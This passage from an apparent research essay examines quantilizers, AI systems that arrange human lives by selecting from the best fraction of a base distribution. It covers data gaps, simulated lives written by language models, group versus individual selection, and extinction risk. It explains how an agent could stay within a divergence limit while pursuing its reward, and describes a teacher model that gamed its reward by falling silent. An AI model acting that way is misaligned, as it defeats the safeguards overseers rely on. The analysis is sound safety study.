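The available models would probably fail this test by a wide margin. Cabezas and Montorsi had their model continue 1,500 lives for twenty years beyond the end of the data, and checked only the form of the results, such as whether each event had a starting month and a duration. Errors typically began around the seventh or eighth year, and only 5% of the sequences reached the twentieth without one. No real record breaks these rules, because the program that writes the records follows them. So ε is at least 95% for continuations of that length. Operators could discard the malformed lives but would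 have little reason to trust the content of the rest. Shorter continuations, or ones within the years covered by the training data, should do much better.

LifeSentence has a subtler error. After someone becomes single, it overpredicts the end of a job as the next event by 26 percentage points. If only one life in 25 includes becoming single, this error alone puts ε at about 1%.

Passing the test would not prove that a model is good enough, because a better detector might still tell its records from real ones. The test also needs about 40,000 records, half of them real, to distinguish 50.5% accuracy from chance with reasonable confidence, and the LifeSentence test set has only 13,121 people. For an ε of 0.1%, the number rises to about 4 million, which only a source like the Danish registers could supply.

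A coarser record would make the model easier to fit. If the record gave only a person's occupation and age at death, operators could estimate the probabilities by counting, and ε might be tiny. But the AI would then have to fill in almost everything about the life.

### Catastrophes with no entry

The estimate of p assumed that any catastrophe that happened would appear in the records. If the operators define a catastrophe as a long prison sentence and search the German data, they will find none, because those data have no entry for prison. The calculation would then give the same reassuring 0.0046%.

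Selection rules can also remove catastrophes from the data. Everyone in the Danish data was alive at the end of the eight years, so the death rate for those years is zero. The Italian data exclude people whose records stopped before 2015, which removes many who died or emigrated. The Biobank includes only people who lived long enough to join. An AI that arranged people's lives using any of these records would conclude, and promise them, that early death is almost impossible.

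Somebody working without papers on a farm, or locked in a relative's house, is even less likely to appear in a social security file than to answer a pollster. An enormous sample can therefore still miss the people whose lives went worst. Operators should not treat a count of zero as strong evidence. They should look for an outside estimate, such as prison statistics or death registers, and use the higher figure.

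### What the record leaves out

Even a perfect model of the records would support a guarantee only about recorded events. In the Italian social security data, an average working life is a sequence of 232 tokens, each one of 661 possible tokens, which amounts to at most about 270 bytes of information. The AI could match every token while the person it is planning for has no friends, no say in where she lives and no pleasure in anything she does.

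The life of the sedated man alone in his flat would look excellent to an evaluator that had only Delphi's records. They omit jobs, relationships and prescriptions, so they would show neither his isolation nor his sedative. They include only the first diagnosis of each disease, so one episode of depression looks the same as thirty years of it. They also omit injuries, so a beating would appear only if it led to another diagnosis or killed him. His life would look worse in the German panel, which would show that he had no partner or work, though he would still rate his satisfaction ten out of ten.

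As with survey answers, a good record is weaker evidence of a good life once an AI has set out to produce that record. Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating the patterns in their model as causes that someone could use to change a person's health. life2vec likewise predicts better survival for managers, but promoting a sick clerk to manager may only lengthen her hours.

Richer records would fill some of the gaps. Shmatko and colleagues suggest adding prescriptions, blood tests, self-reported health, data from wearables and perhaps doctors' notes. Prescriptions would reveal the man's sedative, and a wearable might show that he hardly leaves his flat. For the German panel, Liu and colleagues name residential moves and involvement with criminal justice as major omissions. With these added, operators could count prison sentences instead of assuming there were none, and see whether somebody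 had to move home repeatedly.

Friendship and freedom are harder to record. Phone data could show how often a woman talks to her sister but not whether she dreads the calls. A diary might reveal this, if she kept one honestly and was willing to let an AI read it.

More detail also weakens the bound. Adding a field to the record can never reduce ε, because two sets of lives that differ on the shorter record still differ on the longer one, and the new field may add more differences. A model that gets jobs and diagnoses almost exactly right could still be badly wrong about how they relate to friendships. Operators who added fields would therefore cover more kinds of harm, but with a weaker guarantee about each unless they also had many more lives to learn from.

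Drawing from real records avoids this penalty, so richer data are most useful when the AI copies a life somebody has lived. With a few thousand detailed biographies, including interviews with the people and their families, it could pick from the top tenth with no model error. But it would seldom find a close match for a particular person's past, so it would usually have to copy something smaller, such as how somebody in a similar position changed careers or recovered from a divorce.

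## Simulated lives: people written by language models

Official records can show that a woman changed jobs twice and saw a doctor in March, but not that she was lonely. A language model can describe loneliness at any length, because it has learned from novels, diaries and forum posts in which people write about their feelings. An AI could generate thousands of life stories with such a model, use them as the base distribution and have the evaluator rank them.

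In *Synonymix*, Chen and Kumar (2026) generated stories of this kind. They turned real people's background answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, into short first-person paragraphs, one per person. They gave each paragraph to a language model with a prompt based on the psychologist Dan McAdams's life story interview, which asks people about the experiences that shaped them. One paragraph describes an unmarried 26-year-old man who studied optometry, earns between $50,000 and $60,000, and grew up with his mother. In the model's story, his mother irons a shirt while the radio plays Motown, he loses his job, and he sits at the kitchen table with his partner and a pile of unpaid bills.

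Because the paragraphs come from real respondents, the stories can have roughly the right mix of ages, jobs and incomes. They are also very cheap. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) paid $180 for 20,000 short stories, less than a cent each.

The model made up the optometrist's inner life. His survey answers include nothing about pride or fear. They do include four siblings, none of whom appears in the story. Nearly every scene ends with a lesson or a resolution, even the one where he loses his job. An evaluator might reward the hopeful tone, although it isn't based on any real man's experience. The feelings in a generated story depend on what people tend to write about such events, rather than on how the person's life is going, as they would in an honest diary.

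### How alike the stories are

Hamilton and Mimno sent four models five short requests, such as "Write a story", a thousand times each. At least one of 11 words occurs in 88.3% of the results. "Lighthouse" is in 51% of the stories and "keeper" in 48%. The name Elias is in 26.5% and occurs about 900 times as often as in contemporary novels. For the one model whose training data are public, fewer than 4% of the stories in the later stages of training contain any of the 11 words, so the models did not simply copy the most common stories in their training data.

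These requests were for fiction and gave no details, so starting from a survey respondent would probably remove most of the lighthouses. But Chen and Kumar noticed that their life stories, which had different facts, were still very similar in structure and style. Several mention fluorescent lamps or a kitchen floor, and the optometrist's mentions both. To get stories that the model rated as unlikely, they tried verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers along with their probabilities. The unlikely stories had the same stylistic features. This was an informal observation about one model.

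Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, measured similarity more carefully. They took 44 writing prompts from a Reddit forum, each with two stories by people, and had ten models write two stories for every prompt. An automated judge, which agreed with human judges on 82% of a test set, then compared one story with two others and picked the one with the more similar plot. When people had written the first story and one of the two candidates, the judge picked that candidate only 31% of the time. When a model had written both, the figure was between 80 and 90% for most of the larger models. Telling the models to write something as different as possible from all the earlier stories hardly made their stories less similar.

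The human judges also took some stories by people and decided whether another person's story or a model's was more similar to each. They chose the model's 73% of the time, though there were only 11 comparisons. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that the most advanced models write something close to the average human story. An average is usually closer to any member of a group than another member is. Someone who read generated lives one at a time could therefore find each one believable without noticing that they were much alike.

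### Answers that vary too little

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared models with people more directly in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They created each "digital twin" by giving a language model one person's answers to more than 500 survey questions, then had it answer new questions as that person. The same people also answered the new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' answers varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant in 140. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged only 0.20.

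The twins' answers were also closer to those the model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to represent. The twins answered more often than those people that others can be trusted. Their answers were most accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, so a base distribution built this way would probably represent poor people's lives worst. Switching to newer models, up to Gemini 3 Pro, didn't improve the results.

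Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, had three models answer survey questions as Turkish respondents. The spread of their answers was 40 to 56% of the spread among real respondents, and it fell to between 20 and 37% when he added invented backstories to the characters. A life story is a long backstory, so a pool of life stories could be narrower still.

In another test, Özkan built characters from the values reported by real respondents and had them vote in a past national election. The largest party won 42.6% of the real vote, but 88% of the characters chose it. He explains that the survey left out what decides many votes, such as identity and the appeal of particular candidates, so the model could not distinguish supporters of two different parties. Two nurses of the same age and income can likewise have very different lives, and a model given only these facts will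 tend to write the more typical life for both.

### What a narrow base distribution does to a quantilizer

Suppose that the true wellbeing of real lives follows a bell curve, and that generated lives have the same average but half the spread, which is roughly what Özkan found for survey answers. Suppose also that the evaluator is perfect, and that a catastrophe is a life as bad as the worst one in a thousand real lives. Wellbeing is measured in standard deviations among real lives.

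| | Real lives | Generated lives |
|---|---|---|
| Average wellbeing in the top 10% | 1.755 | 0.88 |
| Best of a million lives | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Catastrophe rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3 billion |
| Fraction q that gives an average of 1.755 | 0.1 | 0.0006 |
| Limit on the increase in risk at that q | 10× | about 1,700× |

The generated lives include almost no catastrophes, but also almost none of the best lives. About one real person in 130 has a better life than the best of a million generated ones, and a quarter of real people are above the cutoff for the top tenth of generated lives. The missing lives would include those of a contented hermit and of a surgeon who gave up medicine at 50 to build boats. Some of the people the AI plans for might have wanted a life like that, but the AI would offer them a slightly better version of the typical life.

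Operators disappointed by these results would be tempted to select more strongly. To match the average of the top tenth of real lives, they would have to keep only about one generated life in 1,700. The limit on risk would then be about 170 times looser than with real lives at q = 0.1.

The catastrophe rate of one in three billion describes the lives the model writes, so it may lead operators to overestimate their margin of safety. When the AI gives a real person one of these lives, illness, accidents and other people's decisions still occur at their usual real-world rates. If one in a thousand real people with the optometrist's history comes to a terrible end, a man given that life has about the same risk, even if no generated optometrist ever comes to such an end. Operators therefore need to estimate the catastrophe rate, p, from real lives.

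In this example, the model error ε is the extra probability that the model gives to middling lives, about 0.32. The limit (p + ε)/q is then useless unless operators keep about a third of the stories or more. This error can matter even when the extra lives seem only dull, because a generic life can have a hidden harm of its own. If an evaluator liked the calm of Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouse stories but didn't notice the loneliness, a selection with q = 0.5 would consist entirely of those stories.

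### Staying close to an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that an agent can stay close to a model that imitates people and still not behave like those people. In RLHF, developers usually penalise the agent for departing from a base model that predicts human text. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It grows very large if the agent often does things to which the base model gives a very low probability.

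The simplest proof concerns an action that people never take. An imitator that gives this action a probability of, say, 1% can still be a good imitation. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes takes the action. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses the imitator as its base distribution could take the action every time.

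Training doesn't remove these small probabilities, because it penalises an imitator heavily for ruling out things people do, but only lightly for giving a little probability to things they don't do. In unfamiliar situations, it also makes sense for a careful imitator to leave many possibilities open.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem makes this precise for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any explanation that fits the data, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, and then predicts that the person will pursue the agent's score as effectively as possible. If the event and the score are simple to describe, the second explanation is only slightly longer. No amount of data from before the event can distinguish the two, so the imitator must keep giving weight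 to both. An agent can therefore wait for such an event and then pursue the score while adding only a small, fixed amount to its divergence from the imitator. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

No one in the training data has lived under an AI that arranges people's lives, so a model has little basis for predicting how people would behave under one.

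Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a language model played a teacher and got more reward the more positive the student's replies were. The base model, Mixtral, played the student, and the teacher could diverge from that same model only up to a fixed limit. Under the larger of two limits, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies too, which earned a neutral score. Getting into this pattern used up much of the allowed divergence, but staying silent afterward added almost none. Under the smaller limit, the teacher fell into this pattern only some of the time, but another language model still preferred the base model's conversations in 85% of comparisons.

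The equivalent in a simulated life is the sedated man alone in his flat. Once a story has settled into identical quiet days, another one is a likely continuation, and an evaluator that mostly penalises bad events would not penalise it.

The paper acknowledges that its idealised imitator is unrealistic and that current systems are too weak to test the theory directly. Its results are also about KL penalties, and it mentions quantilizers only as a closely related method. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 can have a divergence of at most 4.6, compared with budgets of 10 and 20 in the paper's experiment. The theorem's extra code would almost certainly take far more than the 6.6 bits of selection that this q allows, so it poses little danger when the AI makes a single choice among whole life stories. It is more relevant if the AI selects each chapter separately, because keeping the top tenth at each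 of 20 chapters could make a life up to 10^20 times as likely. Operators should therefore generate whole stories before they select any.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that uses several plausible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. If these probabilities add up to less than one, the imitator queries a human with the remaining probability. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. A quantilizer over lives that used such an imitator would restore the original 1/q bound, without the ε term.

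Nobody yet knows a practical way to build this imitator. Several existing language models could serve as a rough substitute, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the main possibilities. Existing models probably don't, because they share so many biases. For example, if they all write about lighthouse keepers far too often, even the lowest probability that any of them assigns to a lighthouse keeper is far too high.

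### The case for simulated people

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider the lack of variety one of several solvable problems. They cite a test on 70 experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects, after adjusting for measurement error. In another study, a model given transcripts of interviews with 1,052 Americans predicted their survey answers 85% as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did. Anthis and colleagues suggest adding emails, messages, photographs and friends' accounts to the interviews, which would also help with the made-up inner lives.

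The 85% is less impressive than it sounds. The twins that Peng and colleagues used scored a similar 88% in an earlier test, but the twins' answers had a correlation of 0.20 with people's answers to new questions. Accuracy can be high when correlation is low because a model that always gives a typical answer is seldom far wrong. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins were 75% accurate, and the same model without any personal information was 73% accurate.

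Defenders can also blame some of the sameness on the training that turns models into helpful assistants. Thennal D K and Hatzel's results partly support this. Of their ten models, the one with the least such training wrote the most varied stories, and raising its temperature, a setting for randomness, made them even more varied. But its stories still seldom resembled those written by people.

Operators could try to correct the model with real samples, for example by giving more weight to generated lives of the kinds that are too rare. If the generated lives had half the spread of real ones, a story two real standard deviations above the mean would have to count about 200 times. Finding such a story is the larger problem, since 10,000 real lives include about 230 at least that good, but 10,000 generated stories would usually include none.

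Özkan instead asks the model for the whole distribution of answers and then assigns the answers to characters based on real respondents. This made the spread too wide in all three models, at 126 to 137% of the real spread. With a spread of 130%, catastrophes in the earlier example would be almost nine times too common. A further correction reduced the spread to 111% and made the answers more accurate overall. A similar correction might work for a satisfaction score, but correcting a whole life story would require knowing the real distribution of everything in it.

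Another approach is to combine fewer real people with many simulated ones. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) tests this by hiding some people's answers and checking whether predictions from their digital twins can make up for the lost precision. How many people the twins can replace depends on how well they track differences between people. With a correlation of 0.20, even unlimited twins can replace only about 4% of a sample, or 40 people out of 1,000. Replacing half would take a correlation of about 0.7.

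In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half checked how much the simulated people varied. They recommend drawing conclusions only about broad group patterns when variation is too low. That would rule out using such simulations as a base distribution, because the 1/q bound depends on rare individual lives.

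Anthis and colleagues think simulations are already good enough for pilot studies, in which suggesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. Operators could run a pilot test of an evaluator by asking a model for a thousand lives that look excellent but are miserable, starting with variations on the man in the flat, and checking how many the evaluator would rank in the top tenth of real lives. This would reveal faults in the evaluator that the operators could fix before the AI arranged anybody's life, though it wouldn't show how common such lives are.

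## Whole populations: choosing many lives at once

So far the AI has chosen one life for one person. An AI that arranged life in a whole town would have to choose thousands. With individual quantilizing, it could pick each person's life separately from the top fraction q of ordinary lives. With joint quantilizing, it could draw whole populations, score each one as a unit, and pick one from the top fraction q.

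Taylor compared quantilizing two identical games separately with quantilizing them as a pair. In each game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and wins that amount, and the base distribution makes every number equally likely. If q is 0.125, a quantilizer that treats the games separately always names numbers above 0.875 and wins an average of 0.94 per game. A quantilizer that selects pairs chooses from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5, and wins an average of 0.83 per game.

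Suppose that something terrible happens only when both numbers are above 0.875. Random play causes this one time in 64. Separate selection causes it every time, so the risk is 64 times higher, while selecting pairs causes it one time in eight. The 1/q bound holds for pairs but fails badly for separate choices. A cautious player could treat the games separately with a looser q of 0.354, which limits the risk to eight times that of random play and wins 0.82 per game. With only two games, selecting pairs is hardly better.

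### Harms that take several people

Selecting each life separately is as safe as before for harms that happen to one person at a time. Each person's chance of a catastrophic life is at most p/q, so the expected number among N people is at most N × p/q. In a town of 10,000, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.1, that is at most 100 catastrophic lives, compared with an expected ten in an ordinary town.

Other harms depend on a combination of lives. Suppose a town has five doctors, and one ordinary doctor in ten emigrates. If the evaluator ranks every doctor who emigrated above every doctor who stayed, individual quantilizing at q = 0.1 sends all five abroad. None of them has a bad life, and each is only ten times as likely to emigrate as before. But if doctors normally decide independently, the AI has raised the chance of losing all five from one in 100,000 to certainty. Joint quantilizing over groups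 of five doctors at the same q would raise that chance to at most one in 10,000.

Quantilizing each life separately can make a particular combination of N lives up to (1/q)^N times as likely, because each life can become up to 1/q times as likely and these factors multiply.

Taylor considered getting around this by assuming that the total harm is the sum of the harm each choice does on its own. Individual quantilizing then keeps the total within 1/q times the ordinary amount. Her counterexample is an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the record spells out the code of a hostile AI, that AI starts up. A coin toss would make each trade half the time, so someone who assumed additive harms would conclude that the trader was at most twice as dangerous as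 a coin, even though a coin would essentially never produce that exact sequence of a million trades.

A trader that quantilized each minute independently wouldn't produce the sequence either, and Taylor's intuition was that separate choices are usually safe. But more ordinary harms also depend on combinations. MIRI mentions a system that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A million people selling all their shares on the same Monday might do damage, even though one person doing so would not.

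Taylor left open whether some weaker assumption would be enough. Operators might assume, for example, that no serious harm depends on more than two people's lives, which would limit the increase in risk to a factor of 100 when q is 0.1. That assumption might be reasonable for violent marriages and feuds between neighbours, but it would not cover epidemics, bank runs or towns without doctors.

### What it costs to select whole populations

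Joint quantilizing keeps the 1/q bound for every harm, including those that depend on millions of people, but it barely raises the average score in a large population. Suppose the lives in each population are independent draws from the base distribution, and a population's score is the average of its members' scores. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the sum of N scores has a standard deviation of √N, so their average has a standard deviation of 1/√N. For large populations, these averages approximately follow a bell curve even if individual scores don't. The top 1% of a bell curve averages 2.665 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting the top 1% of populations raises the average score by about 2.665/√N.

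The table uses q = 0.01, so joint selection can make no combination of lives more than 100 times as likely as in the base distribution. The last column shows what separate selection would achieve if the operators loosened it until it met the same limit.

| Number of lives (N) | Limit on a combined harm, separate selection | Gain per life, joint selection | Gain per life, separate selection loosened to the 100× limit |
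|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100× | 2.665 | 2.665 |
| 4 | 10^8 × | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 10^200 × | 0.27 | 0.099 |
| 10,000 | 10^20,000 × | 0.027 | 0.0016 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^2,000,000 × | 0.0027 | 0.00002 |

Separate selection at q = 0.01 raises every life by 2.665 regardless of population size, but its limit on combined harms is meaningless for 100 lives or more. Joint selection keeps the 100× limit more efficiently, and its advantage grows with the population. Even so, a gain of 0.0027 is tiny, equivalent to moving 6,000 people out of a million up one rung on Gallup's ladder.

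The gain is so small because good and bad luck average out. Almost all populations of a million independent lives are about equally good, so it makes little difference which one the AI chooses. For the same reason, a bad evaluator can do little damage of the ordinary kind. If one life in a thousand is catastrophic, a population of a million contains about 1,000 such lives. At q = 0.01, an evaluator that ranked the worst populations highest would raise this to about 1,084 with joint selection, whereas separate selection could raise it to 100,000.

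Animal breeders face the same problem when they select whole groups. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014) give a formula for how well this works in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. If the animals in a group are unrelated and don't affect one another, the response to selection falls with the square root of the group's size. Breeders avoid most of this loss by grouping relatives, which tend to be similarly good or bad, so the groups differ more from one another.

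Human lives also vary together, because people share wars, recessions and governments. If any two people's scores had a correlation of 0.01, the gain for a million lives would rise from 0.0027 to about 0.27. The AI would then mostly select populations with peace and competent governments, which is probably what its operators would want. But shared circumstances can also harm many people at once, so a bad evaluator could do far more damage than in the example of the 1,084 lives.

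A distribution of real populations is also hard to find. Gallup surveys about 140 countries, so the top tenth would contain 14. If none of the 140 had suffered some society-wide catastrophe, the operators could be 95% confident that its rate was below about 2%, which would limit the risk to 21% at q = 0.1. Even this bound assumes that countries are independent samples, but neighbouring countries often share the same wars.

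### Good lives that do not fit together

Lives selected separately may also be impossible to combine. Suppose 5% of people employ a full-time housekeeper and another 5% work as one. If all the employers are in the top tenth and none of the housekeepers are, half of the lives that the AI picks at q = 0.1 will involve employing a housekeeper, but nobody will work as one. Similarly, a town with ten head teachers could end up with plans for a hundred but the same number of schools.

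Status causes a less visible problem. Economists call a good positional if its value depends on how much of it other people have. A man may rate his life at 9 partly because he earns more than his neighbours. If the AI gives all his neighbours incomes like his, the record still matches, but he no longer earns more than they do.

Suppose, as a simple model, that half of the variation in scores comes from people's standing relative to one another, which must average zero across any population, and the other half from things like health that everyone can have at once. Lives in the top tenth score on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.88 of that comes from standing. If the AI gives everyone such a life, the contribution from standing averages zero, so the AI delivers only half of the improvement expected from the scores.

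Joint quantilizing avoids both problems if the operators draw from real populations. A real town has as many housekeepers as its employers need, and its residents' scores already reflect that some of them earn less than others. Populations built from independent draws don't have these properties, so the √N calculation, which assumed independence, left out part of what makes joint selection useful.

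Operators could also compromise by selecting small groups. If the AI picked each household of four from the top 1% of households, the average life would gain about 1.33 standard deviations, or more if members of a household tend to do well or badly together. Husbands, wives and children would fit each other, and any harm within one household would become at most 100 times as likely. Harms that depended on several households could still become more than 100 times as likely, and the households might not fit each other if, for example, they all wanted to hire housekeepers.

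### Hens and quail

Poultry breeders have measured what happens when the best individuals do well by harming others. Laying hens in a shared cage may peck one another, sometimes to death. Ellen and colleagues' review separates the effect of an animal's genes on itself from their effect on each of its cage-mates. Suppose that in cages of nine, an aggressive hen lays ten more eggs a year than a peaceful one, but makes each of her eight companions lay two fewer. She is the best layer in an otherwise peaceful cage, but she lowers the cage's total by six eggs. If a breeder fills a cage with hens like her, each one lays six fewer eggs than a peaceful hen would among other peaceful hens.

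In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) selected groups instead. Starting in 1982 with White Leghorns, he caged hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a whole. The table shows the change between the second and sixth generations.

| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
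| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the increase in eggs came from hens living longer, since days survived doubled while the daily laying rate rose by less than a third. By the sixth generation, the selected hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens that lived alone, whose death rate was 9.1%.

This experiment did not include a line selected for the best individuals, so it doesn't compare the two methods directly. Some of the fall in deaths may also have had other causes. Ellen and colleagues found a 20% difference in survival between birds of the same generation at two locations. When they selected hens under commercial conditions, using the survival of relatives in family groups, the effect was much smaller. The selected hens lived 13 days longer than unselected hens in the first generation, 12 days less in the fifth and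 19 days longer in the sixth. The breeders had to choose parents before they knew much about survival, so the selection was weak.

Muir made the direct comparison in Japanese quail, kept in groups of 16 and bred for weight at six weeks. He selected one line only for each bird's effect on its own weight, and the other for its total effect, including its effect on cage-mates. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* gives the results over 23 rounds of selection. The line selected for total effect gained about 0.52 grams per round, while the other gained nothing and its deaths rose by 0.32 per round. Both figures are only about twice their margins of error, but other species show the same pattern. When one researcher tried to produce larger populations of flour beetles by selecting individual beetles, the next generation's populations were smaller.

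But the best individuals don't always harm the others. Mink that bite more also get bitten more, so selecting those with the fewest bite marks should make the whole group more peaceful. Ellen and colleagues found no consistent pattern across species and traits. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for high-scoring human lives, but some, such as the lives of good teachers, must benefit the people around them.

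*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* points out that the most productive hens are also the nastiest, and argues by analogy for evaluating groups of scientists instead of individuals, because a scientist's work affects colleagues in ways that an individual record doesn't show. The AI would face this problem with every life it copied, because it would know how well somebody did among ordinary people but would be placing that life among others from the top fraction.

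Group scores also capture harm without identifying who caused it. Muir did not have to watch which hens were pecking, because the damage lowered the cage's total. Similarly, an AI that scored whole towns could select against lives that harm others without knowing which lives those were. This is easier than training an evaluator to recognise such harm in each record, but it works only if the harm stays within the group. Muir's cages kept each group of hens apart, whereas a town's factory can poison the next town's river without lowering its own town's score.

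Breeders also repeat their selection every generation, while the AI in these examples selects only once.

### Choosing a whole human future

The largest population the AI could choose is everyone, over a long period. The base distribution would then consist of possible futures for humanity, and the catastrophe rate p would include the chance that humanity dies out.

The natural part of this chance appears to be small. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates it from how long *Homo sapiens* has survived, which is at least 200,000 years. If the risk were as high as one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower, and probably below one in 87,000 a year. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the probable limit falls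 to one in 870,000 a year.

Such a search is flawed because an extinct species can't carry it out. The Danish register data had a similar problem, since everyone in them was alive at the end. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that the flaw matters less here than one might expect. If extinction were very likely, the few species that survived long enough to study their own past would mostly have developed science quickly, so they would see a much shorter record than humans do. In their simplest model, correcting for the flaw multiplies the strictest limit by at most about 1.2. The argument fails if developing science always takes a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

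They offer no such reassurance about dangers people have created. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord, one of the three researchers, put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) calls this "quite a specific number, and an alarming one". In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord explained that the figures behind it were best guesses, mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten. He said that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the risks from pandemics and AI had changed in both directions, but that none of the numbers had moved far. A more recent podcast, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, still gives his total as roughly one in six.

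The table turns these estimates into limits for a quantilizer that picks one future for the next century.

| Estimate of the risk over a century | p | Limit at q = 0.5 | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, two million years of *Homo* | 1 in 8,700 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Natural extinction, probable limit | 1 in 870 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 11% |
| Natural extinction, near-certain limit | 1 in 140 | 1.4% | 7% | 71% |
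| Nuclear war (Ord) | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| Pandemics (Ord) | 1 in 30 | 7% | 33% | none |
| AI whose goals conflict with people's (Ord) | 1 in 10 | 20% | none | none |
| All existential risk (Ord) | 1 in 6 | 33% | none | none |

If natural risks were the only ones, operators could keep the top tenth of futures and still guarantee a fairly low chance of extinction. If the risk is one in six, the bound rules nothing out when q is a sixth or less, and even keeping the better half of futures allows a risk of up to one in three. The rows are not quite comparable, because Ord also counts disasters that people survive but that permanently destroy humanity's potential.

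These limits again assume the worst possible evaluator. Most evaluators would give a low score to a future in which everybody soon dies. The more worrying futures end badly but score well. If the evaluator averaged people's wellbeing over the century, ninety excellent years followed by extinction could outscore an ordinary century with many more centuries to come. A world where everyone lived like the sedated man alone in his flat might score even higher, and Ord's definition would probably count it as an existential catastrophe. If one existential catastrophe in twenty could score as well as an excellent future, the limit at q = 0.1 would be 8%, about half the risk that Ord thinks people already face.

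Operators could make the bound more useful by lowering p before the AI chooses anything. In his talk, Ord describes two ways estimates of climate risk have fallen. People cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which reduced the risk. Climate scientists also narrowed the range for how strongly temperatures respond to carbon dioxide, which showed that the worst outcomes had always been less likely than previously estimated. Either kind of progress would let operators select more strongly with the same guarantee.

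They would still need a sample of futures to choose from. Nobody has records of futures, so a model would have to generate them, and its errors would add to p, as they do with generated lives.

### Deciding one year at a time

The AI could decide what to do each year, after seeing how the previous year went, instead of choosing a whole future in one draw. The 1/q bound for a single draw is a poor guide in this case because the factors multiply across years. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth every year for a century could make some sequences 10^100 times as likely as they are under the base distribution.

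Kosoy's multi-step version of quantilizing gives a guarantee for this kind of problem. The world has a finite number of states, and each action changes the chances of which state comes next. Every state has a known score and an unknown penalty, which is never negative. A base policy, meaning a rule for acting such as doing what people ordinarily do, replaces the base distribution of lives. The agent knows only that the penalty is small on average under the base policy. It looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result, and the guarantee depends on how much more time the agent spends in each state than the base policy would.

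For a single life, the states might be kinds of year. If people ordinarily spend one year in 50 seeing almost nobody, and the AI makes no kind of year more than ten times as common, they will spend at most one year in five that way. The AI can't just keep the best tenth of years, because years depend on one another. For example, nobody can be in their first year of marriage every year. The AI has to choose among the patterns of years that its actions can produce, and it must avoid any state that the base policy never reaches.

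Kosoy proved that this is no harder in principle than ordinary maximising. If each year counts for less than the one before by a constant factor, the agent can use a fixed rule that depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose actions at random. A computer can find this rule in time that grows only moderately with the number of states.

The guarantee requires harms to add up over time, the assumption Taylor thought might be dangerous. The penalty for a whole history must be a weighted average of the penalties for its states. Ten lonely years in a row then count about the same as ten lonely years scattered over a lifetime, or one lonely year for each of ten people. Most people would consider the unbroken decade much worse, yet the limit of one year in five allows the AI to give one to everybody who lives to 50.

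Operators could fix this by including more of the past in each state. "The tenth lonely year in a row" would then be a separate state, and if one ordinary year in 2,000 is like that, the same tenfold limit would allow at most one in 200. They could also describe a whole town in each state, so that "no doctors left" became a state that the base policy seldom reaches. But each added detail creates more states and makes each one rarer, so the AI has to stay closer to ordinary life to keep every state within the limit. If each state described everybody's whole history, the limit would apply to whole populations, and if lives were independent, the √N penalty would apply again.

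## The best lives of 1800: what a fixed base distribution leaves out

The 1/q bound keeps people close to ordinary life, and most of the examples so far have used today's ordinary life. Ordinary life was much worse two centuries ago. If operators had built their AI in England in 1800, used the lives of that time as the base distribution, and never changed that distribution, the AI would still be choosing among those lives today.

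### What rank and money could buy

Around 1800, between a quarter and a third of English children died before their fifth birthday. Fewer than one in 200 do now. Life expectancy at birth was about 40, compared with about 81 today.

Even the most privileged families died far younger than ordinary people do now. Royal babies of the eighteenth century lived about 49 years on average. In a comparison quoted in the blog post *Historical Heresy*, England's ducal families (the children of kings, queens, dukes and duchesses) lived no longer than the general population before 1750, but about 20 years longer by 1850–74. Ordinary life expectancy was then about 41, so a duke's child could expect to live about 61 years, still about 20 fewer than an average English baby today.

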